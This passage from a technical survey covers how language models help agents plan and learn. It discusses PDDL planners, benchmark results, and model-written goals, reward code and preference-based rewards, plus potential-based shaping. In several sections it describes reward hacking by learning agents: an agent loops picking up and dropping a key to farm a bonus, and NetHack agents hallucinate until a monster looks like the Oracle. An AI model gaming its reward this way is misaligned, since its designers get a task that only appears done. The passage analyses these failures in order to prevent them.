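### Handing the search to a classical planner

The remaining remedy removes the language model from the search altogether. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for classical planners. One file defines the kinds of object and the possible actions, and another gives the starting facts and the goal. The unlocking action in DoorKey could look like this:

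```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (beside ?d) (holding ?k) (locked ?d))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

Given similar entries for moving and picking up, a planner searches through sequences of actions and tracks the facts each would produce. It finds that "unlock" needs "holding", that "pick up" supplies it, and that the agent must reach the key first. This search could not produce the faulty plan at the start of this section. But the plan can still fail if the description is wrong. If the language model omits the condition "holding", the planner will send the agent straight to the door, because that plan is valid under the description. The planner also needs a starting position for the key, so an agent that hasn't found it must explore first.

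La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, automated the whole process. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into the two PDDL files, and a planner such as Fast Downward tries to find a plan. The model then uses the planner's logs and the validator's error reports to revise the files, for up to four rounds. Finally, it translates the plan back into ordinary language.

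The table shows success on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark. "Mystery" and "obfuscated" problems replace meaningful names, so a model cannot rely on familiar words.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
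| Mystery blocks | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low, given that the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets without help. The settings may have given GPT-5.4 little room to reason, in which case the table exaggerates the planner's advantage. GPT-5-mini also marked the answers, and its scores varied by up to 12 points when it marked the same answers three times.

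Formal planning didn't help on every task. It gave GPT-5.4 no clear gain on scheduling meetings or trips, which depend more on satisfying many constraints at once than on finding a long sequence of actions. On Sokoban box-pushing puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78% alone but only 20% with the planner. Writing a correct formal description of a problem can be harder than solving it.

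### Do language models plan, or only propose plans?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, and his colleagues have argued since the early 2020s that language models cannot plan. On this view, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, a model retrieves something that resembles a plan from its training, and further training only improves the retrieval. The evidence included plans that read well but failed a formal check. Performance also collapsed when researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, although renaming actions shouldn't affect a planner that understands the structure of a problem.

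That evidence has weakened. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition on 360 new problems in eight domains. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

| Planner or model | Solved | Solved with random names |
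|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The October 2026 test used GPT models older than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the large improvement between those two is a strong reason not to generalise from the test. Some of the problems GPT-5 was tested on were far larger than PlanBench's, and one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps.

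Kambhampati's side can cite the drop in problems solved when the names are removed. It can also cite Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to recognise four of the eight domains from their structure, which may let it draw on similar problems from training. But the model solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't, so recall of familiar puzzles doesn't explain its success. Language models are still weaker than the best classical planners at some kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Language models also use far more computing power than classical planners, which often finish in seconds.

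Part of the disagreement may come from treating planning as one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two abilities better than one. The model of two abilities that fitted best was

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

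where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns a number into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and 20% on the other answers correctly only 18% of the time.

The first ability, judging whether an action is possible now and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second barely improved. It covers which states the agent can ever reach and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way, such as holding the key in DoorKey. This fits the failures on the 8-puzzle, where a list of valid moves substituted for the first ability but not the second. However, the study didn't include any of the largest models.

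The two sides recommend different designs, but both keep a formal check. Kambhampati and colleagues propose LLM-Modulo, in which the language model suggests plans and reliable external programs test them and report any faults. They don't accept a model's review of its own plans as a substitute, and the Critic results support them on this. Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether models can plan is nearly settled. They favour combining a model's ability to handle ordinary language and incomplete descriptions with the guarantees and speed of classical planners. La Malfa and colleagues' system is one such combination.

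Either design is easy to build for DoorKey, because the rules are short and the program can read the state exactly. A kitchen robot lacks both advantages, but it can still use success reports, object lists and error messages, which require only a way to detect that a step has failed.

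## Letting the language model set goals and rewards for a learning agent

Every planner described so far needs something that can already carry out its steps, such as a simulator, a robot's skills or a controller for a grid game. Without these, the agent has to learn by acting, and a language model can help by setting what earns a reward. A separate policy, usually a small neural network, learns with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. The language model is used mainly during training, so the finished policy doesn't have to call it at every step.

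The language model can suggest goals, write the reward as code, or judge which of two situations is better. In each case, the agent learns to collect the reward it receives, which may differ from what the designer intended.

### Rewarding suggested goals

Du and colleagues call their method ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models). It trains an agent before the agent has a task, so the environment's own reward plays no part at this stage. Each environment step goes as follows:

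1. A captioner describes the agent's situation in words, for example that it sees water, grass and a cow, faces the grass and carries a sapling.
2. The program adds this description to a list of allowed verbs and two solved examples, then asks "What do you do?" The language model answers with a short list of goals, such as "drink water" and "place plant".
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
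4. The agent acts, and a second captioner names what it just did, such as "drink water".
5. A sentence encoder compares this caption with each remaining goal by cosine similarity. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, it becomes the agent's reward. Otherwise the reward is zero.
6. DQN updates the policy.

DQN trains a network to predict each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes a random one to explore.

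Step 3 prevents the agent from earning the same reward over and over. When Du and colleagues left it out, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and stopped exploring.

### What the agents learned in Crafter

Du and colleagues first tested ELLM in the Minecraft-like game Crafter. They made exploration harder by replacing the game's all-purpose "do" action with combinations of a verb and a noun. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, most of them useless, such as "drink furnace". They also made enemies easier to beat and halved the wood needed for a crafting table.

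Agents trained with ELLM unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. An oracle that rewarded only sensible goals reached 9, and three methods that reward novelty stayed under 3. One of the three used exact information from the game to reward every new combination of verb and object, sensible or not. ELLM's advantage over that method therefore comes mainly from the language model's ability to pick out actions worth trying.

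That sense was far from perfect. Du and colleagues sorted the goals that the model suggested and those that earned a reward:

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Makes no sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | build a house | 5.0% | 0% |

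About a third of the rewarded goals made no sense. The agent only has to attempt the action in front of the right object, so it is rewarded for trying to mine grass while facing grass, even though nothing happens. It can't earn rewards for most goals that are wrong for its situation, since it can't drink water where there is none.

The examples in the prompt also revealed 6 of the 10 sensible actions for which the agent received rewards. Du and colleagues tested the effect of this with a second prompt that showed only two goals. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agents explored about as well as before. Bad suggestions seem to do little harm as long as the language model also keeps making good ones.

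A missing suggestion does more harm. The model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone, so the agent never earned a reward for making one. To give the agent another way to find such steps, Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty reward or telling the model what the agent has already achieved.

The value of this training depends on whether it helps with a real task later. Continuing to train the same network on a new Crafter task worked badly, and the agent often forgot even how to move around. Du and colleagues had more success when they trained a new agent and let the old policy choose half of its exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method that made some progress on all seven test tasks, though results varied a lot between runs, depending on which skills each agent had learned.

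These experiments relied on perfect captions from the game's own data. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It missed 11% of achievements on average, and it always missed chopping grass, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. Its errors also led to rewards for things agents hadn't done, mostly when two goals shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". With this captioner, ELLM performed somewhat worse but still reasonably well.

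### Housekeep, where accuracy mattered

Housekeep is a simulated home in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would normally keep them. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked the model a yes/no question about every pair of object and place, such as whether a vase belongs in the sink, instead of asking it for goals. The agent earned a reward for picking up a misplaced object and for putting it in a place for which the model's answer was yes.

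The model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places in every room. It approved 85.7% and 87.5% of the right places in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 66.7% in the other two. ELLM beat the novelty methods in three of the four rooms, with by far its largest leads in the first two. Four rooms are too few to measure how ELLM's lead depends on the share of right places the model approves, but a link makes sense. Each object has only a few right places, so one wrong rejection can remove the only reward for putting it away correctly.

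Some of the errors were matters of taste. For example, the model classified the living-room table as a suitable place for a vase, but the crowd workers who defined the correct places did not.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function, the code that computes a numerical reward for each step. People usually find this hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

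Their method, Eureka, automates the trial and error. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and the actions. The search then works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A fast simulator trains a policy with each one.
3. The program measures each policy by the task's true score, such as whether the robot hand turned the cup, and keeps the best reward function.
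4. GPT-4 receives that function with a summary of how the true score and each part of the reward changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran the five-round process five times per task, for a total of 400 reward functions, each with its own training run.

They tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The paper reports that Eureka's rewards beat the expert ones on 83% of tasks, by 52% on average. In the breakdown, Eureka equals or beats the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to include ties. On the group of 9 tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the true score instead of the training summary in step 4.

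Eureka keeps one candidate from each round and discards the rest. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep them all in a tree, in which each branch starts from an earlier reward function and changes it. The program picks the next function to work on by the highest value of

score = V + λ × [ √(2 ln(N + 1) ÷ n) + s ]

where V, scaled between 0 and 1, is high if the function or its descendants trained good policies. N counts the visits to its parent and n the visits to the function itself, so the square root favours functions that the search has rarely tried. The term s is the language model's own estimate of how promising the function is, which helps early on, when nearly every candidate scores close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, which shifts the effort from trying new ideas to improving the best ones. To extend a branch, the model may change the structure of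 a function or its weights, borrow from the best functions elsewhere in the tree, review the branch's history, or try something deliberately different.

Gao and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 80 reward functions on seven robot tasks. They scaled the results so that an agent trained with the bare task score as its reward gets 0 and one trained with an expert's reward gets 1. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63.

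FrankaCabinet, a robot-arm task, dominates the GPT-4o averages because the expert reward barely improved on the bare score there, and the scale divides by that improvement. RF-Agent scores about 10.7 on this task and Eureka about 6.9, but on the other six tasks they average about 1.3 and 1.2. RF-Agent's advantage with the weaker model is more convincing because it holds on all seven tasks.

Both methods need a true score to choose between candidate reward functions, and they need a simulator fast enough for hundreds of training runs. The true score also gives some protection against agents that collect the written reward without doing the task, because such an agent gets a low true score and the search drops its reward function.

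Wang and colleagues studied what happens with far fewer attempts. Their model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote reward functions for MiniGrid games. A function of this type could look like the following made-up example, which pays 0.2 the first time the agent holds the key:

```
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated,
              truncated, info, state):
    if info["carrying"] == "key" and not state.get("had_key"):
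        state["had_key"] = True
        reward = reward + 0.2
    return reward, state
```

Rewards that the language model wrote in a single attempt often lowered the agent's success rate. In the 5×5 DoorKey game, success fell from 99.8% without any added reward to 85.3% with the model's reward. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap, it fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. Most of the failures came from the model misreading what the variables meant or from "reward flooding", in which the added rewards pile up until they outweigh the task's own.

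Wang and colleagues then trained an agent briefly with each reward function, checked the results for signs of known faults, and gave the model a report so that it could revise the code, up to three times. One such sign is a high total reward with little success. With these revisions, success on the 8×8 DoorKey game reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for the bare reward. In LavaGap it recovered only to 54.4%, still below the result without any help.

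It is less clear that the revisions caused the gains. When the first prompt already fully described the variables and warned about common faults, revising gave no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons. Writing several functions at the start and picking the best was also competitive with revising. On the 8×8 game, success varied far more between reward functions (a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points) than between training runs with the same function (0.3 points). It therefore makes sense to try several model-written rewards before blaming the learning algorithm.

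### Rewards learned from preferences

Reward code needs facts that many environments don't provide. Judging a situation is often easier than writing a formula for it, and *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) built a reward from such judgements in NetHack, a dungeon game. A short message, such as "The door opens," accompanies 10% to 20% of the game's screens.

Motif has three phases. First, Llama 2 70B, an open language model, reads many pairs of messages and picks the better one of each pair, or neither. Next, a small network learns to give each message a number r that agrees with these choices, under the formula

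P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If message a has a value of 2 and message b a value of 0, the formula predicts that the model prefers a to b 88% of the time. Training adjusts the values until the predictions match the recorded choices. An agent then learns by PPO with these values as its reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward. The large model is used only before the agent starts to learn.

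Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. In tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents never succeeded without Motif but made significant progress with it. Klissarov and colleagues also steered the agents by adding one sentence to the prompt. Telling the model to prefer agents that fight raised the number of monsters killed by 150%, and telling it to prefer gold raised the amount collected by 106%.

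*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared the main kinds of model-made reward on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot manipulation. Only rewards learned from the model's preferences worked in all four. Asking the model directly for a numerical reward worked nearly as well on the easy web tasks but fell behind on NetHack, and reward code written by the model worked only where the environment supplied suitable facts. Rewards based on the similarity of embeddings did worst. ELLM also uses embedding similarity, but it compares two short phrases in almost the same vocabulary, which is easier than comparing a raw observation with a description of a goal.

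The same study includes DoorKey on the 8×8 grid. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, although nobody had told the model that these actions mattered more than others. An agent trained on the learned reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the bare reward.

Preferences are unreliable when the model misinterprets the images. On a robot task called sweep-into, an agent trained with a reward from a small image-reading model succeeded only 15% of the time. Training that model further on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o raised the agent's success rate considerably.

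### How a helpful bonus goes wrong

Rewarding the key in DoorKey seems harmless, since every successful route includes it. Suppose a designer, or a language model, adds 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key. The agent can then pick it up, drop it and pick it up again, earning 0.1 every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5.0

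With a bonus of 0.2, which Wang and colleagues give as a typical size, repeatedly picking up and dropping the key is worth about 10. The game's limit of 640 steps hardly changes this sum, because discounting has shrunk the rewards to almost nothing by then. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1, so the best policy under this reward is to stand still and keep picking up and dropping the key.

A smaller bonus can help. At 0.01, the loop is worth about 0.5, less than the goal, but to choose the bonus the designer has to know how much the goal is worth from every position and how the agent might cycle. ELLM avoids the problem by rewarding each goal only once per episode. Motif divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode, so the reward for the second appearance is an eighth of the first, and for the third a twenty-seventh. The total never exceeds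 about 1.2 times the first reward, however often the agent repeats the event.

Both rules require a memory of the episode, because a reward without memory is the same for the first key pick-up as for the fiftieth. Klissarov and colleagues tried replacing Motif's counter with a prompt that told the model to avoid repetition. This worked when the model compared sequences of observations and kept supplying new preferences while the agent learned. Performance collapsed when all the preferences came from before training, and was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation.

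Giving a bonus only once still doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right behaviour. In a version of DoorKey where the door is sometimes already open, a ten-step detour to the key would reduce the agent's discounted reward by about 0.1, but a single bonus of 0.2 would outweigh that loss. The agent would therefore learn to fetch a key it doesn't need.

Klissarov and colleagues found a stranger case in NetHack, in a task where the agent has to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Earlier methods had made no real progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward plus the game's own succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mould, then kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other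 characters. The agents then waited near a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle, and the program counted the task as complete.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick because they lacked the survival skills it requires. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that work properly by themselves produce the wrong behaviour when added together. The trick also depended on the prompt's wording. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

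### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is a form of added reward that rules out the key loop for good. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which gives every state a number for how promising it is. On a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the environment's reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. In DoorKey, let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise:

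- Picking up the key pays 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099.
- Dropping it pays 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. This comes one step later, so it counts as 0.99 × −0.1 = −0.099.

The two cancel exactly, so every further round adds 0. The endless loop is therefore worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer it to the goal.

The same cancellation happens along any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the potential of each state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounted total is

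F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is set by where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding the discounted change in a potential function to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the potential function is useless. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer must know more about the environment to rule this out. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that were not based on a potential function. In one experiment from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it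 was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalized for riding away from it.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when episodes end, every final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise, shaping can change which policy is optimal. For example, if a designer sets Φ by distance to the goal in a lava maze, a lava tile beside the goal has a high potential, and an agent that steps into it keeps the shaping reward it received for approaching the goal. Setting the potential of all final states to 0, whether they are successes or failures, removes the incentive to step into the lava.

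### What the theorem does not fix

A bad potential can still slow learning. Suppose a model assigns a potential of 0.9 to standing at DoorKey's locked door and 0.1 to being anywhere else, whether or not the agent has the key. The agent then gets a shaping reward of about 0.79 for walking up to the door and about −0.80 for leaving to fetch the key. It would recover the loss by returning with the key, but a new agent hasn't learned this yet and may spend a long time at the door. Fetching the key remains the best policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy within the training budget.

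*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start out raised by the potential. Advice in this form therefore works as a first guess, which saves the agent time if it is good but has to be unlearned from experience if it is bad.

Under the theorem, shaping also preserves behaviour that the environment's reward favours by mistake. In the NetHack task, the program counted a hallucinated Oracle as a success, and no choice of potential would change that. Klissarov and colleagues also ran a version that counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif still did well, though it succeeded less often.

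Potential-based shaping also can't replace the kind of training ELLM uses, where the agent has no task reward. With only the shaping reward, every policy gets the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the agent has nothing to learn. A designer who wants an agent to explore before it has a task must use rewards that the theorem doesn't cover, and watch for the agent repeating a loop to collect them.

### Potentials from a model's judgement

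These properties suit language models, whose judgements are useful on average but sometimes wrong. Müller and Kudenko show a small image-reading model two pictures from the agent's experience, with a sentence that describes the goal, and ask which picture is closer to it. A network learns a value r from the answers, as in Motif, but the program uses that value as a potential instead of a reward:

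Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), and Φ(s) = 0 for final states

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the potential stays below 0.9. Since success gives a reward of 1, the step into the goal gives at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a larger potential, that step could give a negative reward to an agent that was already close to the goal. As the agent reaches new situations, the program collects new comparisons, updates the potential and recalculates the stored rewards. The guarantee also holds when the potential changes over time.

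Müller and Kudenko found that agents learned faster this way in two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, even though the small model often chose the wrong picture. More accurate answers gave larger gains. A method that uses such answers directly as the reward needs them to be much more accurate, because the agent will pursue whatever they reward.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, published in August 2026, applies the theorem to a language model that plans in words. The model lists subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is a multiple of this rating. The researchers checked the guarantee on an environment with three states. The best policy was the same as without shaping, even when the potentials were deliberately misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the environment's reward.

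The formula as printed uses the current subgoal for both potentials, even on the step where the subgoal changes, so the terms no longer cancel. If the agent finishes "get the key" at a rating of 1 and the next subgoal starts at 0.2, a reward of about 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79 is left over. This acts as a bonus for finishing the subgoal, and an agent that dropped the key before the model rewrote its plan might be able to earn it again. Using the new subgoal for the new state makes the terms cancel, but then finishing a subgoal lowers the potential and the agent is penalized for it. A potential that counts finished subgoals and adds the progress on the current one avoids both problems.

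The researchers also tested the planner alone by giving Qwen-2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, 20 MiniGrid tasks for which they had written the correct subgoals by hand. On average, its plans covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals. The plans had eight steps, while the correct ones had between three and four. About five steps per plan matched no correct subgoal, such as "Turn left to face the wall". The scoring matched steps by shared words, so it may have missed some good steps that were worded unusually.

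In a small trial on the 6×6 DoorKey game, this wordiness kept the agent on the first subgoal throughout all three runs. The program moved on to the next subgoal only when it recognised phrases such as "pick up", and the model's plans never matched them. The agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. With three runs of 30,000 steps each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

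The trial didn't test the shaping. The researchers switched it off because rating every state would have taken about two model calls per environment step, or weeks of computing on their hardware. They planned a full study on BabyAI, ALFWorld and Crafter with eight baselines but had not run it when they published the framework.

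## Training the language model itself by reinforcement learning

When a language model supplies goals and rewards, they train a separate network, and the language model's own weights don't change. If it misjudges what the agent can do, it will make the same mistake in the next episode. Alternatively, the language model can be the policy, choosing every action while reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. Carta and colleagues did this with GLAM (Grounded Language Models), which they tested in BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes the agent's surroundings in sentences such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".

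### From command names to a policy

At each environment step, GLAM builds a prompt from the six commands, the goal and a short-term memory, which consists of the last three observations and the last two actions. A shortened, made-up prompt looks like this:

```
Possible actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle
Goal: go to the green ball
Observation: You see a green ball 2 steps left, a wall 3 steps forward
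Action:
```

The model doesn't write an answer. The program scores each command by its token probabilities, as SayCan does with skill names, and a function called softmax turns the six scores into a policy:

P(a) = e^(log p(a)) ÷ [sum of e^(log p(b)) over all six commands b]

Since e^(log p) is p, this divides each command's probability by the total for all six. If "turn left" has a probability of 0.20 and the other five add up to 0.30, the policy chooses "turn left" 40% of the time.

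To learn, the agent also needs a value function. Carta and colleagues attached a value head to the model, a small extra network that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt into one number, the estimated future reward. PPO then trains both parts in rounds:

1. The agent plays with its current policy. In GLAM, 32 copies of the game run for 40 steps each, which gives 1,280 steps of experience.
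2. For each action, the program subtracts the value head's estimate from the reward that actually followed. The difference is the action's advantage A, which is positive if things went better than expected.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and corrects the value head's estimates. The program then collects new experience with the changed policy.

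The characteristic part of PPO is a limit on the size of each change. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, training maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If "turn left" went better than expected, there is nothing more to gain from raising its probability once it has gone from 40% to 48%. This keeps one lucky batch from transforming the policy.

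### What pretraining contributed

The model was Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, which is small for a language model. In each episode, the agent got a random task in a room with eight irrelevant objects. The task was to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, do two things in a given order, or unlock a door. The reward came only at the end.

| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
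| Flan-T5 trained with GLAM | 0.8 after 250,000 steps, 0.9 after about 600,000 |
| Same architecture, pretrained only in its word embeddings | under 0.2 after 1.5 million |
| DRRN, a small network designed for text games | under 0.2 after 1.5 million |
| PPO agent that receives the grid as codes instead of sentences | almost 0.4 after 1.5 million |

The second row is the most informative because its agent lacks pretraining but is otherwise nearly the same as the pretrained model. The agent in the last row received codes for object types and positions, which are easier to learn from than sentences, but it still learned much more slowly than the pretrained model.

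Pretraining helped partly by steering the model away from irrelevant commands. Before reinforcement learning, when the goal was to go somewhere, Flan-T5 gave high probabilities only to the three movement commands. Carta and colleagues added the useless commands "sleep", "think" and "do nothing", which slowed the other agents but not Flan-T5. The benefit depended on the model's size, and a version with 80 million parameters learned far less well.

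The early benefit of pretraining also depended on keeping the model's original output layer. A new layer that produces one number per command would be faster, because the model would run once per step instead of six times. But when Carta and colleagues made this replacement, the agent needed about 250,000 steps to pull ahead of networks without pretraining.

The final average was 0.89, but results differed greatly between tasks. The agent mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded at only about 0.2 of the tasks with two actions in a given order. If the five kinds of task were weighted equally, the average could be at most 0.84, so the easy tasks must count for more. Carta and colleagues note that agents finish these tasks faster, so they come up more often. The agent never learned to unlock the door reliably. It did not learn to look for a key of the right colour, although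 text often mentions keys that open doors.

### Knowledge and habit

Carta and colleagues then changed the wording of the environment without further training. The first four rows of the table cover the mix of tasks, and the last three cover only the task of going to an object.

| Change | After training | Before training | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar nouns, such as "chair" for "key" | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
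| Invented names, such as "faze dax" for "red key" | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "take" for "pick up" | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| None (going to an object) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Commands in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The paper's main text reports a 13% drop for invented names, but the detailed results in its appendix, which this report uses, show almost none. In a separate test on going to an object, success fell from 0.82 to 0.74. By any of these figures, the agent copes well with objects it has never encountered. It has learned to use descriptions of position, such as "2 steps left", whatever the object is called.

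The trained model performs far worse when the commands are renamed. With synonyms, its score rose from 0.02 before training to 0.12 after. Carta and colleagues take this as a sign that training on one word also helps with its synonyms, but the evidence is weak because an agent that acts at random scores 0.15. With French commands, training even made the model worse. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to produce particular tokens in particular situations, and this habit doesn't extend to other words with the same meaning.

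Training also easily overrides the agent's prior knowledge. In another test, "turn left" turned the agent right and vice versa. The agent did worse at the very beginning, then learned about as fast as in the normal game.

### Why long action names lose

Multiplying token probabilities puts long action names at a disadvantage, as it does with SayCan's skill names. Suppose one action name has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has a single token with a probability of 0.3. The longer name scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, less than the shorter name's 0.3, although each of its tokens is more probable.

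BabyAI's commands are all short, so the problem hardly arises there. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, encountered it in Overcooked, a cooking game, where "pick up the tomato" has more tokens than "serve the dish" and got a lower probability even when it was the right move. Their method, TWOSOME, divides the logarithm of each score by the length of the name before the softmax. In the example above, this gives the longer name a score of 0.5 and the shorter one 0.3, so the policy chooses the longer name 62.5% of the time instead of 45%.

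Length can mean tokens or words, and the difference turned out to matter. The model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first token typically has a probability below 20%, but "op" is almost certain to follow it. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, normalizing by the number of tokens gives "chop" a score of √(0.1 × 0.95) = 0.31, which would beat a one-token verb with a probability of 0.2. Normalizing by the number of words treats "chop" as one unit and leaves its score at 0.095. Counting tokens therefore triples the score, even though the second token adds almost no information.

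Tan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on two Overcooked tasks and two VirtualHome tasks. They used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains added ones, in this case about 4.2 million. This made it possible to train on one GPU. With word normalization, the agent learned the best policy on all four tasks. Without normalization, it learned quickly at first but then suddenly got much worse on three of the tasks. Tan and colleagues explain that the bias towards short names speeds up learning if the short names are right, but makes training unstable. Token normalization reduced the instability but slowed learning in Overcooked.

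In one VirtualHome task, the agent learned from reward something that text hadn't taught it. It had to bring chips and milk to the living room, turn on the television and sit down. It couldn't press the switch with both hands full, so it had to put something on the coffee table first. It learned this from a reward given only at the end of the task, whereas SayCan's planner needed extra examples in its prompt for a similar constraint. An ordinary PPO agent learned nothing in VirtualHome until Tan and colleagues removed the irrelevant actions from its list, and even then it failed the television task.

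Tan and colleagues name the time and compute required as the method's main limitation, since training a small PPO agent from scratch takes far less of both than fine-tuning a language model.

### Training with written reasoning

GLAM and TWOSOME score a fixed list of actions without having the model generate any reasoning first. Many researchers now have the model write out its reasoning before giving an action. The policy's probability then covers the whole text, so training makes both the reasoning and the action more likely when they lead to success.

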